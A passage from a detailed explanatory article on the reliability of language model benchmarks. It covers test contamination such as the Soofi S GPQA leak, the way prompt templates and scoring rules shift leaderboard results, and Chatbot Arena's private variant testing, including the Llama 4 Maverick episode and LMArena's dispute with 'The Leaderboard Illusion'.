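where P is the public score and Q the private one. A model with 60% on the public test and 30% on the private one gets 0.33. It would get the same result whether it had cheated on MMLU or simply found sentence-ordering harder.

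Liang and colleagues add up such ratios into a "rugged score", which was positive for all 14 models they list and highest in the Qwen and Phi families. They interpret this as overestimation, but some of it looks like a formatting problem. On the computer science questions about which passage comes next, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 3.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 37.8%. A private score lowered by formatting raises the rugged score even if the public score is not inflated.

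The 2025 edition has the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 44.3%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 43.1%, a gap smaller than the standard error of either score. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.2% and DeepSeek-R1 got zero. Both are strong models, and ArxivRoll marks answers in the wrong format as wrong, which probably explains their scores. A 2026 edition with 1,121 questions follows the same design. New questions protect ArxivRoll from memorised answers, but its rugged scores are poor evidence of how much contamination inflated the older results.

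### NitiBench+: a private half from the start

Recht and colleagues wanted a benchmark whose creators collected more data than they needed, divided it at random and kept one part hidden. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) come close to this in *NitiBench+*, a test of Thai law. They drew 1,670 items from the decisions of three courts. Their leaderboard ranks 33 models on 500 held-out items, balanced across 17 areas of law, and they released a matching validation set for developers to practise on. The top score is 7.78 out of 10. The highest score among open-weight models, which anyone can download, is 6.39.

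Since both sets come from the same collection and have the same balance of subjects, they should be about equally hard. If a model later does much better on the public set, overfitting will be the likely explanation. The sets are too small to reveal mild overfitting, though. On a right-or-wrong test with 500 questions in each set, a model with 70% accuracy would need a gap of almost 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Most of the drops on GSM1k were smaller than that. The official answers also come from real court decisions, so a model trained on those decisions could have an advantage on both sets, and no gap would appear.

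Legal tests are also harder to rebuild because the right answers change with the law. Two years after the team behind NitiBench+ released its earlier benchmark, 2.3% of the citations in that benchmark's main part no longer matched current law. NitiBench+ therefore grades each answer by the law in force on the day of the decision. When models were given the current text of a section that had changed since the decision, their scores fell by an average of 0.25 points out of 10. Someone who rebuilt a test without checking for changes in the law could mistake a drop like that for overfitting.

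### Soofi S and the rephrased GPQA questions

A case from July 2026 shows how easily practice material can contaminate training data with test questions. A publicly funded German consortium included a dataset of rephrased questions from 25 standard benchmarks in the training data for Soofi S, its open model for German and English. It meant to use only the benchmarks' training questions, which exist for this purpose, to familiarise the model with the formats. But the dataset also contained rephrased test questions from GPQA, including GPQA Diamond, in English and machine-translated German.

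Outsiders found GPQA questions in the training data that the consortium behind Soofi S had disclosed. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026), the consortium documented the error in a new version of its technical report and traced it to the way Hugging Face hosts GPQA, without separate training and test sections. The report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), now leaves GPQA out of its averages, along with a group of held-out benchmarks that the team has withdrawn.

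Common checks would probably have missed this leak. A search for word-for-word copies does not find rephrased questions. Comparing the model's scores on original and paraphrased questions could also fail, because the model had been trained on paraphrases. A rebuilt GPQA with entirely new questions would have had a better chance, as long as the leak had raised the score by more than the chance error. Outsiders found it by reading the data, which they could not do if a company made the same mistake with a private dataset.

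### Training on the test task

The developers of the Soofi S dataset intended it to contain only training questions. If it had, it would have been an example of training on the test task, which means training a model on the kind of question in a benchmark but not on the test questions themselves. Developers can do this with the benchmark's own training questions, similar problems from elsewhere, or problems written by another model.

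A hidden test set does not show whether a model has practised on similar problems. Suppose that two models are equally good at general reasoning, but one has also practised on 100,000 arithmetic word problems. That model will do better on GSM8K, and much of its advantage will carry over to GSM1k because the new problems are of the same kind. Its two scores may match perfectly, so comparing them may not reveal the practice.

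The gain is real and useful to anyone who needs a model for school arithmetic. But the score misleads readers who take it as evidence of broader ability or a better training method. Liang and colleagues tried to detect lopsided training by measuring how much a model's private scores vary across eight subjects. The variation was small, from 0.2% to 1.3%, but every subject used the same three exercises with sentences, so a model with heavy practice in arithmetic would not have stood out.

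Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt correct for unequal practice by giving all the models more of it. Before the test, they train each model on the same set of relevant examples. A model that has already had a lot of practice should gain little from this, while one that has had none may gain a great deal. If model A leads model B by 70% to 60% at first, and B leads by 75% to 72% after both have had the same practice, then A's original lead came from preparation. (These figures are invented.)

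The correction works only for models the evaluator can train, which rules out many that companies keep on their own servers. The corrected score shows how well a model can do after standard preparation, whereas an ordinary leaderboard shows how it performs as released, which may matter more to someone who wants to use it right away.

### When a ranking deserves more trust than the scores

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and this correction, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He trusts a benchmark's ranking more than its scores, provided the models have had comparable preparation. A score depends on details such as how often workers selected a picture, but those details don't change the ranking if they affect all the models alike.

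ImageNet came close to meeting that condition. Researchers usually trained their models on the same set of pictures and competed on method, and the ranking held even though scores fell by more than 10 points. Language models have no common training set. When Zhang and colleagues tested 63 of them, the broad order held, with GPT-4o first on both GSM8K and GSM1k and the weakest models at the bottom. But Math-Shepherd, a specialised model, fell from 12th on GSM8K, where it was ahead of Claude 3 Opus, to 20th on GSM1k, where it was well behind.

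Hardt sees equal practice as a way to give language models the common preparation that ImageNet's shared training set once provided. A ranking that holds up after equal practice is better evidence about the models than one that holds up only on hidden questions, because hidden questions don't remove differences in preparation.

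## The Open LLM Leaderboard: the same prompt for every model

Comparing models fairly requires testing them under the same conditions, even if they had equal preparation. In 2023, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to reproduce the scores that developers had published for their models and found it nearly impossible. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers had not released the code behind their scores, and most had tuned the prompt or setup to give their own model the best chance.

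The team responded with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested every model on the same questions in the same order, with the same software and hardware. It ran on spare capacity in the company's computing cluster and used a free testing program from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. More than two million people visited it over ten months.

### One question, three scoring programs

The leaderboard soon ran into a dispute over MMLU. Its top model at the time, Meta's LLaMA, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated and found three different programs for running the same test. They came from EleutherAI, the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley (whose version Meta had adapted), and HELM, Stanford University's evaluation project.

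One MMLU question is "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" It has four answer options, and A is correct. The three programs put almost the same text around the question. Berkeley's and HELM's prompts begin with a line that names the subject, US foreign policy. EleutherAI's prompt leaves that line out and adds the word "Choices:" before the options. All three programs normally show the model five solved questions first.

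The programs differ more in how they turn the model's output into an answer. Berkeley's program takes the most probable of the four answer letters, while HELM's has the model generate text and gives the point only if it generates the correct letter.

EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the sentence after it. For an answer with m tokens, it added up the logarithms:

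log P(answer) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₘ)

where each p is the probability of a token given everything before it. Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers tend to lose. Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.125, while six tokens with a probability of 0.6 each give only 0.047. An evaluator can divide the sum by m to correct for length, but the score still depends partly on how natural the model finds the wording of each answer.

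The table shows the MMLU scores that Hugging Face got for five models.

| Model | Berkeley (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with Berkeley's program and 3.9 points lower with EleutherAI's. The weakest model in the table, GPT-NeoX-20B, did better when the program scored whole answers, perhaps because it could identify some true statements but not match them to letters.

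EleutherAI changed its program to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard, though it did not conclude that Berkeley's method was the right one. That method, which compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, gave the highest scores on average, but it may help weak models too much by ruling out every other response. It also requires the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models do not always reveal.

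### What a shared template leaves open

Because every model gets the same template and scoring rule, different instructions can't explain a gap between two models, but the shared setup may suit one model better. On GSM8K, the leaderboard's program stopped a model's output at the first colon, so a model that began with a phrase like "Let's work through this:" was cut off before it reached an answer and got no credit. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K for this reason and later did well on harder mathematics problems.

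The language of a template can have a similar effect. Standard programs put English labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" around test questions in other languages. In an experiment with small models, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a 5.3-point gap between English and Spanish results on a school science test. Much of the gap disappeared when the Spanish questions had Spanish labels.

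Early studies found that even punctuation could change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters. In an extreme case, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on one task from 4% to 83%. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, and for GPT-3.5 it was 6.4 points across 320 layouts.

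Sclar and colleagues also found that a layout that helped one model often did not help another, so a leaderboard had no neutral layout to adopt. In comparisons of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, when one model led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

The order of the answers also affected scores. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues moved the correct answer to the same letter throughout MMLU. With the answers in their original order, Llama-2-7B scored 41.8% and came last of the 11 models they tested. It scored 66.4% and came first when every correct answer was A, but scored only 23.4% when every correct answer was D. Its chat version favoured B.

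Real tests spread the correct answers over all four letters, so a bias this strong mostly averages out. But less artificial changes, such as replacing the letters with unusual symbols, still moved some models several places in the ranking. Small changes to the instructions, such as leaving out the subject or writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely affected it. This suggests the scoring rule caused most of the MMLU discrepancy.

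### Are newer models less sensitive?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity came from bad scoring. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model instead judged whether each written response matched the official answer, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's scores across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

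The rankings also became steadier. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. That test has just 198 questions, so chance can reorder similar models, but people who checked Gemma 2's responses to 50 of the questions also found that, on almost half, it was right with some templates and wrong with others.

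A judge model's own prompt can also affect the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. The change in wording altered one judge's preference on two of ten questions and the other's on three. Checking a response against an official answer is less subjective, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical scores from two different judges. They also found that a program that could recognise equivalent expressions did as well as a judge on mathematics problems.

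Models that reason before they answer seem even less sensitive to the prompt. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%, a range that chance could explain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three prompt conditions on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and found no significant effect for any of eight models. The strongest models scored 97 to 99% in every condition, so a better prompt could have raised their scores only slightly.

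In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2026) altered test prompts without changing their meaning. The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
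| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures overstate the risk to a leaderboard. Choosing the most harmful change exaggerates the typical effect, and each test ran only once, so some of the losses are due to chance. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Leaderboards don't add typos to their questions. The two middle columns are closer to a change of template. In those columns, Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than two points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost a great deal.

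Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases, although this count includes swaps between models with almost equal scores. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos and similar errors only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The choice of template therefore matters much less than it did in 2023, but its effect can still be larger than a one-point lead.

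### One prompt, the best prompt or many prompts

HELM's creators defended a single simple prompt by arguing that a good model shouldn't need "model-specific incantations". A shared prompt also takes little effort and gives developers nothing to tune. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this policy affects scores by comparing HELM's standard prompt, which did not ask for reasoning, with four alternatives on six models and seven benchmarks.

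With each model's best prompt, scores rose by 6 points on average and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3 Mini had led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3%. With the best prompts, Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4%. Both leads are smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3 points for each score. The order of the six models by average score across all seven benchmarks did not change.

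Most of the improvement came from prompting the models to reason step by step. This helped o3 Mini least because it already did so without being prompted, which had given it an advantage under HELM's prompt. Its average lead over Claude was 6.1 points with HELM's prompt, 3.4 with each model's best prompt, and 3.3 when both models had the same step-by-step prompt. A better shared prompt therefore corrected the comparison about as well as separate prompts did.

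The case for scoring each model with its best prompt is that people who build products will look for a good prompt anyway. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends this measure for them. On a public leaderboard, however, this measure rewards model developers for searching for better prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studies MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. MTEB lets developers choose their own prompts.

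Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six small embedding models with about 40 prompts per task. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and its rivals kept their defaults. Most models' published scores were above their median score across the prompts tested. This need not be deliberate, since developers may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. No comparable study covers large chat models, whose scores may improve less when developers pick the best prompt.

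The winner's curse also applies to prompts, so part of a best-prompt score is luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly chose the best prompt for GSM8K using 50 questions at a time. The prompt that won most often came first in only about 40% of the trials. To get a fair best-prompt score, a developer has to choose the prompt on different questions from those used to compute the score.

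Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that people who want to compare the models themselves average results over many prompts. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with well over a hundred versions of the instructions for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two equivalent instructions under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. These pairs are extreme cases, since each task had thousands of possible pairs and they tried each instruction on only 100 questions. Strict answer matching on many tasks probably added to the differences.

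Averaging a model's scores over several templates reduces the influence of any one template. If a change of template typically moves the gap between two models by 3 points, averaging over nine unrelated templates reduces this error to 3/√9, or 1 point. Averaging doesn't reduce the error from having too few questions, and it won't help if all the templates share a fault, such as leaving no room for reasoning.

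Averaging over nine templates also takes nine times as many runs if every template covers every question. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents a method for estimating scores for more than 100 templates from a limited number of runs. *TREAT* (2025) evaluates models on programming tasks and averages over several prompts. It found that most models kept the same rank whichever prompt it used, but the differences between prompts were larger on some tasks, including code review and finding security flaws.

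For strong models that reason before answering, one shared prompt is usually enough if there is a reliable way of extracting the answer. Averaging scores over several prompts is most useful for smaller models and for close results. A best-prompt score measures how well a model does with the prompt that suits it best, so it belongs in a separate column, along with the number of prompts the developer tried.

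### New benchmarks in 2024, retirement in 2025

The benchmarks became less useful over time, even with the same setup for every model. In 2024, Hugging Face replaced all of them. Models had reached the human baseline on several, and some developers had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in their training data. MMLU's answer key also contained errors.

The six new benchmarks included GPQA, MMLU-Pro with its ten options per question, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about format. Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the scores, setting random guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 100:

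adjusted score = 100 × (score − chance)/(100 − chance)

Suppose model A scores 0% on a written test and 52% on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10% and 40%. A leads on the plain average, 26 to 25. But guessing would score about 50% on the second test, so on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, A gets only 4. If a result below chance counts as 0, B gets 0 on that test, and B now leads on average, 5 to 2.

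Hugging Face also added support for chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Chat models are trained with these markers, which differ between models. With this option, the models get the same question but not exactly the same text, because identical text would match some models' training less closely.

The new leaderboard still had puzzling results. The chat version of Llama 3 70B had an adjusted score of 4.9 on GPQA, compared with 19.7 for the base version. Hugging Face wondered whether chat training had damaged the model's knowledge, but a template or scoring rule that suited the base version better could have produced the same gap.

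The leaderboard had evaluated more than 7,500 models, many of which hardly anyone used, when burtenshaw, a Hugging Face staff member, announced its retirement in March 2025. burtenshaw listed several leaderboards that other groups maintained and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. One user objected that the replacements mostly covered big providers' models and that the old leaderboard had only needed new questions every few months. The results remain archived, and researchers have used them to audit the ranks statistically.

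HELM stopped expanding a year later. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will get no new evaluations.

### Artificial Analysis and current practice

Specialist organisations now do much of this work. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes the fifth version of the firm's index, which combines nine evaluations. The firm now lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as "legacy" evaluations, and none of the nine is a multiple-choice test, so it no longer has to choose between scoring letters and scoring whole answers for the index.

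Artificial Analysis publishes its prompt templates, the search patterns that extract answers from a model's text, and the instructions for the language models that check those answers. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with open answers, a language model checks whether each response matches the official answer. This is close to the method that Hua and colleagues recommend. Solutions to software tasks must pass a set of tests, and some must also meet a list of requirements, as graded by a language model.

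The firm also repeats some evaluations. It runs the 40 physics problems in its CritPt subset five times and the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times. It runs the 3,000 questions in its own knowledge test once, but it also runs AA-Briefcase just once, even though that evaluation has only 91 tasks and makes up 15% of the index.

Repeated runs cannot make up for a small test. If a model gets half of 40 questions right, the standard error of its score is 7.9 points after one run and, under the assumptions of Miller's example, still 5.4 points after five.

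Six of the nine evaluations also let models use tools, so a shared prompt controls only part of the setup and the harness matters more. Epoch AI also fixes only some settings, giving every model an empty system prompt (no standing instructions) but running each at its own default temperature.

Even identical settings do not guarantee that evaluators are testing the same model. Several companies may offer the same open model through their own servers, and Epoch AI found that the choice of company affected scores more than the prompt did. Some servers cut answers short or returned nothing. One ignored the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high.

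## Chatbot Arena: fresh questions and private trial runs

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write their own prompts and compare the answers of two AI models. It has no fixed questions, answer key or prompt template. LMSYS, a collaboration of university researchers, launched it in May 2023. The project later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. By June 2026 the company was selling evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

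*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a comparison, or "battle", works. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the result.

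### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor rating because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sport. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their battles, and a model rated 10 points above should win 51.4%.

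*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard error of a rating at about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The top ten models were within 15 points of each other, so the leader should beat the tenth-placed model in only about 52% of votes.

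Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model to show how uncertain the ranking is. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above that model's interval. The worst possible rank also counts the models whose intervals overlap that model's interval.

A single rating per model is a simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted. These versions differ in only a few details, and voters judge them on those. The ratings are therefore a weaker guide to how often a new version will beat its predecessor, although correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

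The way Arena collects votes can also introduce bias. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added terms to its rating calculation to correct for both biases.

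### What the votes measure

Developers can't train a model on the answers to questions that nobody has written yet, so the Arena has no answer key to leak. But it also doesn't check whether answers are right. Visitors vote for the answer they prefer, and they may not notice that the more polished one contains an error. Arena has found that an answer's style affects votes, and that the effect differs between ordinary chat and web search.

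The visitors are not typical of everyone who uses AI. Singh and colleagues note that many are software developers and that the site excluded prompts longer than 12,000 characters. One published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mentioned Chaucer.

Some questions also recur. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, examined 197,217 prompts the Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if close matches are included. A developer with one month's prompts can therefore train a model on some of the next month's in advance, though most will be new.

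### Private variants and unequal data

Singh and colleagues began their investigation after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than commercial rivals. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so it has a stake in the outcome. The team collected records of about 2 million battles and audited 243 models from 42 developers.

The published records left out unreleased models. To find them, the team ran a program that collected 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025, asking the models who they were and who had trained them. The Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the survey should not have affected the ratings.

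On the main leaderboard, the program found 37 unreleased variants whose replies identified them as Meta's (27) or Google's (10). Another 16 from Meta appeared only on the leaderboard for questions about images. The method is approximate because four of the 27 were identified from only one or two replies, and a model that another company built from Meta's Llama might also produce replies that name Llama. LMArena did not dispute the count in its published response.

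The site also showed some models far more often than others. On its busiest day, just after its release, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34% of the battles the program collected. One Google model also peaked at 34%, while the only model the program recorded from the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual gap, because each comes from a single day with at most about 200 battles.

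Uneven sampling does not by itself bias the ratings, because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for the opponents each model has faced. But it makes the ratings of rarely shown models less precise and gives their developers less data. Every battle sends the visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can collect all the prompts sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These estimates are based on the number of battles, so they do not show what any company kept or used for training.

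To test how much such data might help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% at the 30% share and 49.9% at the 70% share, a relative gain of 112% from first to last. MMLU scores did not improve, coming in at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

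Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The result could also come from ordinary training on the test task, which makes a model better at a certain kind of conversation. MMLU can't distinguish between these explanations because it is a multiple-choice test. A fairer check would have used open-ended prompts from people who don't visit the Arena.

The paper also criticizes how the site retires models. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts while the mix of prompts changes. For example, the share of prompts not in English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through such a shift changed the final ranking. The simulated models had very uneven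 skills, so the effect on the real leaderboard may be much smaller.

### The best of 27

A company could privately test 27 variants and release only the one with the highest rating, so that rating would tend to overstate the model's performance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Suppose that all 27 are equally good and that each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The chance that one error is below x is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so the chance that all 27 are below x is

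Φ(x/σ)^27

The largest error under this distribution averages almost exactly 2σ. With 3,000 votes per variant, σ is 6.3 points, so the winner's rating will be about 13 points too high on average. Those 13 points raise the predicted win rate against an equal opponent by less than two percentage points, but in September 2026 they were nearly the whole gap between first and tenth place.

The excess is smaller if the errors are correlated. Similar variants give similar answers, so a run of prompts that happens to suit one of them may suit them all. The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the ratings together and can't help one variant beat the others. With a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the expected excess is

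2σ × √(1 − ρ)

This comes to about 9 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 4 points at 0.9. High correlations are likely on a fixed benchmark, but on the Arena, different visitors give each variant different prompts, so the errors should be closer to independent.

Cohere tested the effect of luck by submitting the same image-reading model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance, but a company that could publish only the higher score would have gained several places.

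Real variants also differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the chance error is still 6.3. The variant with the highest measured rating will on average score 42 points above the group mean. About 38 of those points reflect a real advantage in winning votes, and the other 4 are luck.

This distinction is central to the dispute over how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 different variants. An early version of the claim, still in one of the paper's summaries, was about 100 points from only 10. In its technical objection, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argues that such simulations mix differences in quality with chance error, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena has the better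 argument on the size of the bias. But a rival that tests only one variant has to choose it without this help, so it may rank lower even if it has an equally good model that it didn't submit.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated a gain of 32 to 56 points from choosing the best of 27, depending on how the evaluation was set up. Those figures are for a sample of only 4,676 battles, whereas the median model on the live leaderboard had 3,464 votes of its own at launch.

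The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a variant's first 3,000 votes overstate its rating by 13 points and the next 24,000 are unbiased, the combined rating is only about 1.4 points too high. The overstatement is largest at launch, when a new model gets the most attention.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025, appeared in second place on the Arena. The ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the policy as LMArena expected.

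LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. The drop of 30 places is far larger than luck in choosing among 27 equal variants would explain. The two versions were different models, and Meta had tuned the higher-ranked one to win votes.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the private variants, so they could not tell whether Meta had chosen the experimental version because it scored highest. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how large the selection effect is, but it shows that the Arena had let a developer earn a rank with one model and release another under nearly the same name.

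### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomes some of the paper's recommendations but disputes several of its claims. Many of the disagreements about numbers are smaller than they first appear.

LMArena disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's figure had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, whose developers publish the trained model but restrict its use or keep some details of its training private. The revised paper counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, and puts the other open models at 8.9%. The total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

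LMArena calculates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each give a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks toward zero as fresh votes arrive. For 50 equal variants with independent errors, the method used above for 27 variants gives 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 18 from a simpler formula that sets an upper limit, so the two sides nearly agree when the variants are equal.

LMArena also correctly points out that the confidence intervals of Cohere's two identical models overlap. This is compatible with the paper's argument that a company could publish the luckier score. LMArena is also right that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard using an AI judge, not human votes, so the experiment can't show how many points the same training would add on the Arena itself.

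It is harder to establish who could run private tests. LMArena denies having a secret policy and says it published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. It says any developer may submit as many variants as it likes, as long as LMArena has the capacity. By its own count, it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere from January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

But in the same reply, LMArena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew of the option. Both accounts could be true. A list of the requests LMArena received and turned down would help settle the matter.

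The remaining disagreements are about fairness. LMArena argues that large companies test more variants because they build more models, and that showing the best models more often gives visitors a better experience. It told The Decoder that it is good to help developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. Singh and colleagues object that volunteers' votes mainly benefit a few large companies. They want LMArena to publish the score of every variant, limit how many each developer can test at a time (they suggest three), and retire equal shares of open and closed models.

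According to TechCrunch, LMArena rejected the idea of publishing scores for unreleased models. Its objection is somewhat reasonable, since nobody can use those models and a company may abandon them. But these are weaker reasons for withholding the number of variants a company tested. Publishing that number would reveal little about any product and would help readers judge how much of a score might be luck.

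### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives the rules as of October 2026. Developers may still test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". Each variant runs under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena gives the developer the results privately, along with conversation data to help improve the model.

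If a developer releases a model that it tested in this way, Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. The label, which Arena introduced in September 2025, addresses the luck in the early votes, though Arena does not give a fixed number of new votes required.

Other rules address the problem that Maverick exposed. A developer can get a public score shortly before general release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard and retests it before listing it again. Developers must also keep listed models available for at least 30 days.

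Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It usually gives public models equal chances of appearing in battles, but it can adjust these chances to protect the leaderboard or improve visitors' experience. When it calculates ratings, it weights votes to correct for uneven sampling. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

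Arena's rules set no fixed limit on how many private variants a developer can test, and they do not require developers to disclose the number. Arena still does not publish the scores of withdrawn variants. Outsiders can only estimate how many hidden trials it would take to produce a published lead by luck.

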